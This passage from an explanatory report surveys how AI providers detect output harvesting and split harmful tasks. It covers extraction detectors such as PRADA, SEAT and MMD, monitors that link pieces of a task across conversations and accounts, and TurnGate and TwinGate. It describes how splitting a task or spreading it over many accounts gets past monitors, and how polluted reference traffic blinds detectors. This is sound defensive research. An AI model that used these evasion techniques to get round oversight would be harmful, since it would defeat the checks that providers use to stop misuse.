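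Anthropic instead offers to shorten the conversation itself. Its compaction feature, still in beta, can summarise older turns and leave the latest ones unchanged. According to *Compaction*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the model writes a summary when the conversation passes a length set by the customer. The API puts the summary in a special block, and the model continues from there. The customer adds the response to the history as usual, and from then on the API ignores everything before the summary. This also gives the provider a better view of the conversation, because its servers receive the full text and produce the shortened version.

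Developers can also avoid other kinds of editing. Some programs rewrite the system prompt mid-session, for example to add a reminder. The feature described in Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, which only some models accept, lets a developer add the new instruction later in the conversation and leave the original prompt alone. Another beta feature lets developers add or remove tools without editing earlier turns. Programs that delete old tool results to save space can have the server delete them instead, using the feature in Anthropic's *Context editing*.

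Removing a password or personal data is harder, because the customer has to change the earlier text. Anthropic tells developers to delete every thinking block after the secret first appears, and to accept that the model will continue without that reasoning.

Losing earlier reasoning can noticeably hurt the model's work. A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once made the program clear old reasoning at every turn, instead of just once after a session had been idle. Anthropic found that Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Dropping reasoning blocks can also greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap while developers update their software.

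Developers already have a financial reason to leave the history unchanged. Anthropic explains that its discount for repeated text requires an exact match, so a customer who edits an early message pays full price for everything after it. Programs written to save money may therefore already meet most of Anthropic's requirements. Innocent failures should become rarer as developers adapt, but old software and homemade summarisers will probably still cause some.

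### Which program sent the request?

Anthropic's own products, including Claude Code and the Claude.ai chat application, handle thinking blocks automatically, so their conversations should pass the check. Conversations from any other program that only adds to the end of the conversation should pass too. A valid tag proves that the provider's server produced the block, but not which program is sending it back.

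Requests contain some information about the sender's software. Since October 21, 2026, new versions of Anthropic's code libraries for developers have requested the API version of that date by default, so an older version number suggests older software. But the sender fills in the version number, just as a reseller fills in the user profile that names its end customer, and the server cannot verify either.

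A provider also knows the system prompt and tool descriptions that its own agent uses. A request with the same text probably comes from that agent, and one with different text may come from a modified copy or another product. The provider infers this from resemblance, as it does when it recognises a wrapper by its template. To prove which program sent a request, it would need to put a secret key inside the program, and it can't count on the key staying secret on a computer the customer controls. It can be certain only when it runs the program on its own servers.

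## Can the pattern of queries reveal that outputs are being harvested?

Someone distilling a model usually sends thousands of queries and picks them because the answers will help train another model, while other customers ask for what they need. If this difference produces a distinct pattern of queries, a provider could notice the harvesting from the queries alone, even when each one is ordinary. Researchers have been trying to measure the difference since 2018, first for image classifiers and later for language models.

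### The spacing of queries

In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues proposed what they believed was the first generic test. At that time, people copying an image classifier typically had few real pictures, so they sent those first and then sent altered versions of them. This put the new queries at unnaturally regular distances from the old ones. Distances between randomly chosen points in a bounded space nearly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and PRADA checks whether the distances between a client's queries do too.

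For each new picture, PRADA finds the closest earlier picture from the same client that the classifier put in the same category, and records the distance. (To save memory, it searches only a selection of the earlier pictures.) Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ a_i x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

Here x_(i) is the *i*-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance, and the a_i are fixed constants derived from the normal distribution. The numerator estimates how spread out the distances would be if they were normally distributed, and the denominator measures their actual spread. W is close to 1 when the two agree. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ.

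Five distances are too few for a real test but enough to show the arithmetic. The constants for five values are −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665. For the evenly spread distances 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the numerator is 9.87 and the denominator is 10, so W is 0.99. For 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, where four queries are each the same distance from an earlier one, the numerator is 11.1 and the denominator is 20, so W is 0.55.

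On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA with a threshold of 0.96 gave no false alarms. It caught two kinds of extraction after 120 and 130 queries, and a slower kind after 5,560. On traffic signs, the threshold that avoided all false alarms, 0.87, missed one of four kinds of extraction. A threshold of 0.94 caught all four, but it often gave false alarms on a simulated self-driving car. The car photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches, so its pictures are unnaturally spaced, as an extractor's queries are.

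PRADA's bigger weakness is that it assumes extraction needs synthetic queries. *D-ADD* (2025) shows that the test is insensitive to later methods such as KnockoffNets, which query a classifier with natural pictures from another collection. These queries are hard to detect because the distances between natural pictures look natural. The problem is worse for language models because anyone can find plenty of ordinary questions to ask.

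SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner introduced in 2021, counts similar pairs instead. It uses an encoder, a model that turns each query into a list of numbers so that similar queries get similar lists. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) summarises the idea behind it: extraction queries often resemble one another in a different way from ordinary ones. In a set of *n* queries, the share of similar pairs is

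R = (number of pairs with similarity above c) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where *c* is a cut-off learned from ordinary traffic. A set of 1,500 queries contains 1,124,250 pairs. If *c* is set so that 1 percent of ordinary pairs exceed it, an ordinary set should have about 11,200 similar pairs, and a very different number would be suspicious. In the original tests on images, SEAT wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of innocent accounts.

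*FDINet* (2023) compared queries with the classifier's training data rather than with one another, and detected two of six known extraction methods every time. It also looked for several clients whose queries deviated from that data in the same way. Comparing queries with training data is less useful for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, since few questions would be unlike anything in its training data.

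### Comparing new traffic with old traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that tests whether a batch of recent queries, called a traffic window, could have come from the same source as past traffic that the provider believes is innocent. The detector does not assume that extraction has a characteristic pattern.

The detector first passes every query through an encoder, which places questions with similar meanings close together. It then compares the two batches using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For *m* past queries x and *n* new queries y, the squared MMD is

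MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_(i≠j) k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_(i≠j) k(y_i, y_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_i Σ_j k(x_i, y_j)

The function *k* measures the similarity of two queries. It equals 1 when their positions are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The width σ determines how quickly the similarity falls. Liu and colleagues average the results for four widths, from half to four times the typical distance between innocent queries, so the detector can pick up both narrow and broad differences.

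The first term of MMD² is the average similarity between pairs of past queries, and the second is the average similarity between pairs of new ones. The third term, which is subtracted, is twice the average similarity between a past query and a new one. Suppose past queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. If the new traffic is of the same kind, the other two averages will also be about 0.30, and MMD² will be about 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. If the new queries are all about medicine, they might have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another but only 0.25 to the past ones. MMD² is then 0.30 + 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.40.

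Two batches of innocent traffic differ a little by chance, so the detector needs a threshold. Liu and colleagues compare 1,000 pairs of innocent batches and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the differences. This requires no examples of extraction, which helps because a provider rarely knows what queries the next campaign will use. To score a new window of traffic, they compare it with 20 past batches and average the results.

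A threshold at the 95th percentile should produce about 5 percent false positives, and the rate was 5.3 percent when the detector compared each window with only one past batch. The rate fell to 0.3 percent when the detector averaged over 20 batches, because averaging removes much of the chance variation from the score while the threshold still comes from single comparisons.

### How well the comparison worked

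Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairings of extraction queries with innocent ones. The extraction queries came from four published methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions inside a fixed template, and text derived from Wikipedia. The innocent queries included medical questions from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and film reviews, news and other standard datasets. They left a fifth of each innocent set out of the calibration to measure false positives. Each window held 1,500 queries, and in windows with any extraction queries, those made up 5 to 100 percent of the total.

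They also adapted several older methods to the same windows and encoder. The table gives the percentage of windows that each method flagged. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a query is by its distance from the centre of innocent traffic, adjusted for how much that traffic normally varies.

| Method | Innocent windows flagged | 5% extraction | 10% extraction | 25% extraction | 100% extraction |
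|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

MMD has by far the fewest false positives and does best when extraction makes up at least a tenth of the window. Mahalanobis distance catches more of the windows with the smallest share of extraction, but it also flags one in seven windows that contain none.

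Without these adaptations, the image methods barely worked on text. PRADA flagged 51.6 percent of innocent users and 49.0 percent of extracting ones, no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3 and 15.0 percent, respectively. Part of the problem was that each method tested for deviations in only one direction. The adapted SEAT flagged 64.3 percent of the pure extraction windows when it tested in that direction alone, and all of them when it tested in both. In some of the pairings, then, extraction queries must have deviated in the opposite direction.

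MMD's detection rate averaged 59.0 percent at a 5 percent share, but it varied widely between pairings. It was only 4 percent when the extraction queries came from Wikipedia and the innocent ones from SQuAD or BoolQ, two question-answering datasets built on Wikipedia articles. It was 100 percent when the extraction queries were reading-comprehension questions in a template and the innocent ones were original questions from the same dataset. The detector was probably responding mostly to the template, and almost every commercial application also puts its customers' questions into a template.

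The choice of encoder mattered less. Across five encoders, false positives stayed between 0.3 and 1.7 percent, and detection at a 5 percent share ranged from 52.0 to 72.1 percent. Adjusting the threshold is a more deliberate way to trade off detection against false positives. On a subset of five pairings, lowering it from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5 percent share from 74.4 to 83.6 percent, and false positives from zero to 1.6 percent.

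In an experiment that copied a classifier of film reviews, Liu and colleagues also tested two sets of queries selected to be less noticeable. At a 5 percent share, detection fell from 84 percent to 70 percent for one set and 78 percent for the other. It stayed at 100 percent for shares of 10 percent and above. The copies' accuracy also fell, from 76.4 percent to about 67 percent, on a task where guessing gets about half the answers right. These results are encouraging for the provider, but they come from one small task and two ways of selecting queries.

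### Why the traffic has to be grouped first

If 5 percent of queries are extraction queries, a window of 1,500 contains 75 of them. If a provider receives 100 million queries and 100,000 of them belong to one campaign, a random window of 1,500 would contain an average of 1.5 from that campaign. None of the tests used a share close to this 0.1 percent, and there is little reason to think the detector would detect the campaign.

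The formula shows how quickly the signal disappears. MMD² is the square of a distance between two averages. If a fraction ρ of the window is extraction, its average moves only that fraction of the way from innocent traffic towards pure extraction, so the expected MMD² is

ρ² × (the value for pure extraction)

In the medical example above, where the pure value is 0.40, a 10 percent share gives 0.004 and a 5 percent share gives 0.001. The campaign of 100,000 queries, with a 0.1 percent share, gives 0.0000004.

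Larger windows help because they reduce chance variation, roughly in proportion to the number of queries. In the tests on five pairings, enlarging the window from 100 queries to 1,500 raised detection at a 5 percent share from 1.2 to 74.4 percent. But because the signal depends on the square of the share, a campaign with half the share needs a window four times as large. To reach the same 74.4 percent detection at a 0.1 percent share, the provider would need windows of about 3.75 million queries. Even then, this would work only if ordinary traffic differed from past traffic by chance alone, and real traffic changes much more than that from day to day.

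A provider can do much better by sorting the traffic by source before testing it. If one account sent all 100,000 queries, its traffic would fill 66 windows of pure extraction. Even short windows would work, because the detector caught nearly all pure extraction windows of 100 queries.

A campaign can be spread across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts mentioned earlier generated more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 each. That would still be enough for a short window, but some accounts will have sent far fewer. When Khilar split simulated campaigns among 50 accounts, each account sent about 33 queries a week, and testing each one separately caught at most 1 percent of the campaigns. The provider has to link such accounts before this kind of test becomes useful.

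Sorting by source also creates a new problem, because a single account's traffic is usually much less varied than all traffic taken together. A company that uses a model to read invoices may send 1,500 invoices in a row, which would look extremely unusual next to everyone's traffic. Liu and colleagues didn't test this case, since they drew their innocent windows at random from the same datasets as the reference traffic. Their 0.3 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the detector would flag honest businesses. A provider would need to compare the invoice company with similar customers or, unless the account is new, with its own past traffic.

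Testing every query would also produce many false alarms, because 100 million queries fill about 67,000 windows and a rate of 0.3 percent would wrongly flag about 200 of them.

### Keeping the reference clean

The method depends on past traffic containing no extraction queries, but a campaign may already be under way when the provider collects that traffic. Liu and colleagues measured the effect by mixing extraction queries into the reference traffic and recalculating the threshold.

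With 1 percent contamination, false positives stayed at 1.1 percent, as in that experiment's clean run, but detection of windows with a 5 percent share of extraction fell from 59.7 to 31.0 percent. With 5 percent contamination, the detector flagged 62.7 percent of innocent windows but only 0.3 percent of windows with a 5 percent share of extraction. With 10 percent contamination, it flagged 93.9 percent of innocent windows and none of those with a 10 percent share.

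MMD measures how different two batches are but doesn't show which one is contaminated. The detector therefore flags clean windows compared with a 5 percent contaminated reference about as often (62.7 percent) as it flags 5 percent contaminated windows compared with a clean reference (59.7 percent). A window with the same contamination as the reference looks normal.

A provider could protect itself by freezing an old reference that it trusts, but that reference goes out of date. Khilar found this trade-off with the detector for groups of accounts described earlier. It caught 95 percent of campaigns that appeared suddenly, but only 12 percent of those that had grown gradually while the detector was learning what was normal. Freezing the reference raised the detection rate for gradual campaigns to 44 percent, but it also produced false alarms in 5.2 percent of weeks without a campaign, against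 an intended 1 percent.

### What an alarm means

MMD shows that traffic has changed. To conclude that someone is harvesting outputs, the provider has to rule out the many other reasons traffic changes. If a company launches a homework helper, thousands of mathematics questions suddenly arrive with the same template, possibly from a customer with no history. A bulk labelling job or a new coding agent would also shift the distribution.

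Khilar tested the MMD detector on real traffic, using WildChat conversations from successive weeks. The threshold should have produced false alarms in 1 percent of weeks without harvesting but produced them in 11.6 percent. The statistic responded to weekly changes in the number of users and in what they asked about. The detector caught 60 percent of simulated campaigns that used a dataset of generated mathematics problems, 32 percent of those that used generated coding tasks, and 1 percent of those that used Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. These results are much weaker than those Liu and colleagues report, even though campaign accounts made up at least 14 percent of the accounts in each window.

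The difference between mathematics and Alpaca suggests that the detector responds to an unusual concentration of topics. WildChat prompts, which were written by ordinary users, also set off the detector in 27 percent of weeks when Khilar selected them from one narrow topic, but in only 1 percent when the selection was random. The detector could therefore miss a company that distils a general assistant from a broad mixture of questions and flag an honest company with a narrow product.

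The detector for groups of accounts was less specific to distillation than Khilar had hoped. It was based on the idea that generated training sets concentrate on a topic but contain few near-duplicates, whereas groups of ordinary users often repeat one another. But it flagged mathematics questions written by people in 94 percent of weeks and generated ones in 79 percent, and adding several rephrasings of each problem made little difference. Topic concentration is also consistent with the results for the innocent evaluation suites mentioned earlier. School mathematics problems often set off the detector, but MMLU, a test that covers many subjects, did so in only 2 to 7 percent of weeks.

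CAP, a 2026 method, instead scores how much of the range of possible queries a customer has covered, and uses that coverage score to decide when to degrade the answers. When Liu and colleagues used the score only to raise alarms, it flagged 1.9 percent of innocent traffic and 21.4 percent of extraction traffic. Anthropic says its classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting have caught extraction campaigns, but it hasn't published how these tools work.

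Timing is another clue. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses only the times at which each request arrives and its answer finishes. When a program shares a fixed number of workers among many accounts, those accounts take turns in a way that independent customers don't. Starting from a few accounts that another alarm has identified, the method can find others that the same program controls, even if they ask about different things. But a legitimate company that distributes one queue of work over several of its own API keys produces the same timing pattern.

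## Can monitors connect pieces of one task spread over many conversations and accounts?

The statistical tests for distillation need hundreds or thousands of queries, but a split task may take fewer than ten, too few to noticeably change an account's traffic. To find split tasks, a provider has to judge what the requests mean and whether the answers could be combined into something it forbids.

Providers use monitors, which are classifiers or language models that rate how suspicious a conversation is. Most monitors read one conversation at a time. When the parts of a split task arrive in separate conversations, each conversation reasonably gets a low rating, because the goal doesn't appear in any of them. A better monitor that still reads one conversation at a time wouldn't help much, since the missing evidence is in other conversations.

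In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits tasks from hacking competitions into parts, and tested an ordinary monitor on the results. At modest false positive rates, the monitor caught nearly every attempt when all the parts were in one conversation, but only about 20 percent when they were in separate ones.

Researchers have responded by giving monitors access first to the whole conversation, then to everything one user has sent, and then to all users' traffic together.

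### The whole conversation

In 2025, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed lightweight sequential monitors. After each new message, a small, cheap model rates the conversation so far and can detect when a series of harmless steps starts to add up to something harmful. The monitor needs no memory beyond the conversation, which the customer normally resends with every request.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) retested the prompts from that work in a comparison of 17 monitor configurations. Its benchmark has about 6,200 conversations in which an agent talks to a user and calls tools. Some contain split tasks, typically with seven parts. Others contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. The monitor always has access to the full conversation, though some configurations use only part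 of it.

The benchmark also measures whether the monitor flags a conversation at the right time. In one example, the agent first commits to something harmful at message 25 and completes the goal at message 68. A first flag between those messages counts as well timed, one at message 1 is too early, and one at message 71 is too late. The table shows results for split tasks with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. AUC is the chance that the monitor gives a random harmful conversation a higher score than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns show results when the monitor is allowed to flag up to 10 percent of innocent conversations.

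| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's latest message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| All user and tool messages so far (basic prompt from Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues) | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| Everything so far, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious quotations that a first model picks from everything so far | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

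A monitor that reads a single message flags 78 percent of harmful conversations, and one that reads the whole conversation flags about 94 percent. The single-message monitor probably does fairly well because one agent carries out the entire task and eventually has to do something openly harmful. When the task is split across separate conversations, an openly harmful step doesn't have to appear in any of them.

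The timing results are much worse, mostly because the monitors flag too early. An early flag still stops the harm, so it matters less to a provider than a missed conversation. But it suggests that the monitor may be reacting to vocabulary or preparation rather than to a harmful act. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 of the early flags and found that many were responses to preparatory steps, and that in one case nothing harmful had happened.

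How well a monitor transfers to other threats also depends on whether it judges the conversation's content or the agent's actions. Monitors that judged content scored close to chance on prompt injections, with an AUC of 0.52 for the main sequential version. The innocent conversations in that test contained the same hidden instruction, but the agent had ignored it, so only the agent's behaviour differed. A sequential monitor that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.985.

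On most of the models tested, the versions of these monitors that judge actions also flagged 28 to 48 percent of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as errors because the agent did nothing wrong. A provider looking for dangerous customers might want some of these flags, since the customer asked for something harmful. The benchmark is also synthetic. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and another marked where the harm began.

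*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of timing by also considering the answer the model is about to give. The same series of questions can be harmless if the model replies in generalities and harmful if it supplies the last missing detail, so a monitor that reads only the questions can't distinguish the two cases. The paper's monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation and the proposed answer before the customer sees that answer. It tries to block the first answer that would give the customer enough information to do harm.

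TurnGate is a small model with 4 billion weights, trained on conversations about chemistry and computer security, each labelled with the turn at which it became dangerous. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for blocking at exactly that turn and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or in an innocent conversation. In the test set, TurnGate blocked 41.4 percent of harmful conversations at exactly the right turn and 40.9 percent too early, and missed 17.7 percent. It also interrupted 16.6 percent of innocent conversations, although these were deliberately difficult cases that used the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones.

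A sequential monitor that used the much larger GPT-5.2 but read only the user's questions did worse than TurnGate on both measures, missing 41.2 percent of harmful conversations and letting 64.8 percent of innocent ones finish. Access to the proposed answer can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.2 without special training missed 78.7 percent of harmful conversations even when it read the full conversation and the proposed answer. TurnGate's training seems to have been at least as important, but it carried over only partly to new subjects. When Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on chemistry alone and tested it on computer security, it missed 50.3 percent of harmful conversations.

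TurnGate and the sequential monitors share the same limit on history. If the customer opens a new conversation, the monitor starts again with nothing.

### One user's conversations

The next step is to combine everything a user has sent. To test whether this helps, researchers need tasks where splitting gives the user an advantage. Many older safety tests contain questions that a weak, unrestricted model can answer alone, so nobody would need to split them. Others contain questions that well-guarded models answer without objection, so a monitor has nothing to prevent.

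The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues was designed to avoid both problems. It measures the help that someone gains from a strong model, which they call misuse uplift:

uplift = (success rate with the strong model's help) − (success rate with the weak model alone)

If a weak model solves 20 percent of the tasks alone and 50 percent with help from a strong one, the uplift is 30 percentage points. To leave room for uplift, the researchers kept only questions that weak models got wrong, guarded models refused, and several strong unguarded models gave the same answer to. They generated 4,800 candidates and ended up with 50 biology questions and some on computer security.

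Splitting questions into parts helped most against the models that refused most often. GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When the questions were split, a weak model using GPT-5's answers to the parts got 50.6 percent right.

The benchmark also measures detectability. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, rated single requests. Its AUC was 0.71 for jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into answering a forbidden question, and 0.60 for pieces of split questions. Training the classifier on a fifth of the examples raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76, but split questions remained harder to recognise.

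Brown and colleagues then tried two methods of remembering a user's requests. The simpler method keeps up to 100 of the most recent requests. But a user with one suspicious project may also send hundreds of ordinary requests, which push the suspicious ones out of memory. The second method keeps the 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores, however old they are, and gives them to a language model that judges the user as a whole.

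With the second method, Llama 3 70B's AUC rose from 0.71 when classifying single requests to 0.86 when classifying users. The smaller, specially trained classifier improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, which suggests that combining weak clues takes a fairly capable model. False positives still rose considerably when a large share of the requests were ordinary. The method also works only if the provider can link all of a user's requests.

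Today's models can read a million tokens at once, but selecting the evidence first still seems to work better than giving the judge the entire log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested judges on attacks spread over many conversations. One judge read each conversation separately, and another read all of them in order. Both lost about half their recall when the wording of individual messages no longer gave the attack away, even though the full log fitted easily into the model's context window. A judge that received only the 50 most suspicious fragments held up much better. The study is small, with 54 scenarios in each of its two sets and judges from a single model family.

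### All accounts at once

The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues applies this design to the traffic of every account. It doesn't need to know which accounts belong together. Instead, it assumes that the parts of a task resemble one another in subtle ways because they serve the same goal, and it groups conversations by that resemblance. It handles each request in six steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
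2. An encoder turns the same text into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster (a group of similar conversations) and picks the nearest. If even that one isn't similar enough, the request starts a new cluster.
4. The system stores the text and its score in the cluster and discards duplicates.
5. If the request is fairly suspicious, or the cluster has accumulated enough evidence from other conversations, the system sends the request and the cluster's most suspicious texts to a second judge.
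6. The second judge, a language model, reads them together and either allows or refuses the request. Requests that never reach it go ahead.

For step 3, the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Suppose a request has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and two clusters have centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The similarities are 0.8 and 0.6. If the minimum is 0.7, the request joins the first cluster, whose centre moves slightly towards the request. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

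Step 5 is where weak evidence adds up. Say the ordinary monitor refuses a request only at a score of 0.8, and three accounts have sent related requests with scores of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. None of them comes close to a refusal. But the system also adds up the highest scores in each cluster. If the rule requires three texts that each score at least 0.4 and together reach 1.4, this cluster qualifies with 1.5, and the second judge sees all three. (These thresholds are invented; the researchers set the real ones using separate data.)

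The second judge has instructions to give more weight to evidence from several conversations than to repetition within one. It is also instructed not to refuse just because a text mentions software vulnerabilities, since people who defend computer systems routinely discuss them.

### Why it can run on live traffic

A provider could in principle regroup its entire history whenever a request arrives. With *N* earlier conversations and embeddings of length *d*, this regrouping takes on the order of *dN*² operations. Comparing the new request with every earlier conversation takes *dN*, and comparing it with the centres of *M* clusters takes only *dM*.

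If there are 100,000 earlier conversations, 1,000 clusters and 1,000 numbers in each embedding, the three options take roughly 10 trillion, 100 million and 1 million operations. The full cost of a request in the 2026 design is

cost = (ordinary monitor) + (*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *q* × (second judge)

where *M* log *M* is the cost of sorting the clusters by similarity, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to the second judge and 0 if it doesn't. The second judge is by far the slowest part, so the design depends on *q* nearly always being 0.

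Brown and colleagues report negligible additional delay for about 99 percent of traffic, compared with a provider that already runs a language model as an ordinary monitor on every request. The total delay from monitoring is therefore larger. The remaining 1 percent or so, which includes some innocent traffic, waits noticeably longer. The number of clusters also grows with traffic, and the system's memory use grows in proportion.

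### How many campaigns it caught

For the tests, the researchers mixed conversations from their split hacking tasks into a much larger number of innocent ones from agents that write code or browse the web. The ordinary monitor and the new one both used gpt-4.1-mini.

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
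| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The new monitor does better in every comparison. The benefit is probably clearest in the last two rows, where the monitor interrupts fewer than half as many innocent conversations at the same recall.

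In each row, recall is measured per campaign (all the conversations that serve one split task), while the false positive rate is measured per conversation. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one harmful request in it, so the monitor gets several chances, which makes recall look high relative to the false positive rate. A monitor that refused 1.47 percent of conversations at random would catch 1 − 0.9853^10, or about 14 percent, of campaigns with ten conversations each. The 65.8 percent recall is far better than that, but it doesn't mean that the monitor recognises two-thirds of harmful conversations.

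In a test with 272 harmful conversations and a hundred times as many innocent ones, 1.47 percent of the 27,200 innocent conversations, or about 400, would include a refusal.

Catching a campaign early is also more useful. The researchers compared the monitors' slowest detections, at the 99th percentile, in a test with a hundred innocent conversations for each harmful one. The new monitor took 25.4 harmful steps, about 30 percent fewer than the ordinary monitor's 37.2. Part of this difference arises because the new monitor caught more campaigns, 85.0 percent against 68.3 percent, and the researchers counted each missed campaign as taking its full length to detect.

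The test results are probably better than a provider could expect in practice, for two reasons. First, a large provider would see far more than a hundred innocent conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows. With more traffic, more innocent conversations will resemble one another by chance and look slightly suspicious. Second, the innocent conversations came from general coding and web tasks, so few of them would have closely resembled the harmful ones. Security professionals who test their employers' systems send much more similar requests, and the false positive rate for them could be considerably higher.

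On the other hand, gpt-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, and a current model might be a better judge in both roles.

### Two months of adversarial testing

Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the monitor's suspicion scores and how it grouped their requests, which a real attacker normally couldn't see.

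Brown and colleagues found two main weaknesses in the monitor. Parts of the same task sometimes ended up in neighbouring clusters, so no single cluster accumulated enough evidence and review came late. They fixed this by having the monitor consult several related clusters. Ambiguous texts also stayed in memory too long and caused false positives. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the stored texts by how suspicious they are and shows only the top ones to the second judge.

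The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82 percent) in which testers tried to mislead the second judge, and all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. The researchers still conclude that a determined attacker can hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do. People trying to get past a model's safeguards tend to reuse variations of the same attempt, even after they switch accounts, and those variations end up in the same clusters. As related activity built up in other sessions, the monitor flagged more requests. More text within a single conversation raised the flagging rate only for the first several thousand tokens. This is good evidence that the history from other sessions provided information that more text from one conversation couldn't.

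### Matching requests without any account data

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes even less about identity. It treats all traffic as one anonymous stream, with no accounts, sessions or network addresses, and does not use a language model as a judge. It needs the provider's entire recent traffic as its history.

Parts of one task may have little in common on the surface, so an ordinary encoder can place them far apart. The researchers therefore trained an encoder to place them together by purpose. For a part *i* of a forbidden task and another part *p* of the same task, training reduces

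−log( e^(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_i·z_j/τ) )

where *z* is a request's embedding, *j* runs over all the other requests in the training batch, and τ controls how strongly the closest ones count. The value falls when the two parts move closer together and everything else moves away. The training data also includes the complete task, written as one request, which gives the scattered parts something in common to gather around. Innocent requests only push away from these groups and never form groups of their own. When the researchers tried grouping innocent requests as well, performance collapsed.

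TwinGate has a second encoder, without this training, that compares requests by their literal meaning. If a new request is almost identical to an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision, so common innocent requests get consistent treatment. Otherwise, it compares the trained encoder's embeddings and blocks the request if it is close enough to any earlier one. The first part of a task always gets through because it has no earlier part to match.

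In tests on tasks that it hadn't seen in training, TwinGate blocked at least one part of about 77 percent of forbidden tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2 percent. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, after the customer had received one or two answers. Requiring two earlier matches instead of one reduced the share of forbidden tasks it caught to 73 percent and delayed the average first block to request 3.40.

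The false positive rate is per request, so it isn't directly comparable with the much higher 1.47 percent for the monitor that works across accounts. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.2 percent per request would flag about 4 percent of innocent 20-request conversations at least once. The tests also used different tasks and traffic, so they don't show which design is better.

TwinGate takes much less computing power to run. On four GPUs (the chips that run AI models), it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for classifiers based on models with 7 billion weights. It finished while the main model was still reading the request.

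Memory is more of a constraint. A GPU with 40 gigabytes can hold about 6 million earlier requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second. A provider could add hardware, and TwinGate can save space by merging similar entries. In a test that spaced the parts of each task as far apart as possible, TwinGate kept most of its accuracy with room for only a quarter of the traffic. It stores embeddings and decisions rather than text, which might make it easier to use with customers who don't let the provider keep their prompts.

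Because TwinGate ignores identity, it treats a match between two strangers' requests the same as a match between two requests from one person. Suppose its encoder has learned that listing, compressing and uploading files can serve a forbidden purpose. If one programmer asks for a function to list files and another asks an hour later for one to compress them, TwinGate could block the second programmer because of the first one's request. Its published false positive rate covers ordinary requests and the parts of innocent tasks, but the test didn't deliberately include matched benign requests. Sun and colleagues did include them in their study of unlinkable accounts, and adapted versions of TwinGate and of the clustering approach failed to stop split tasks within the limits on false positives.

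## Can watermarks show where a model's text has gone?

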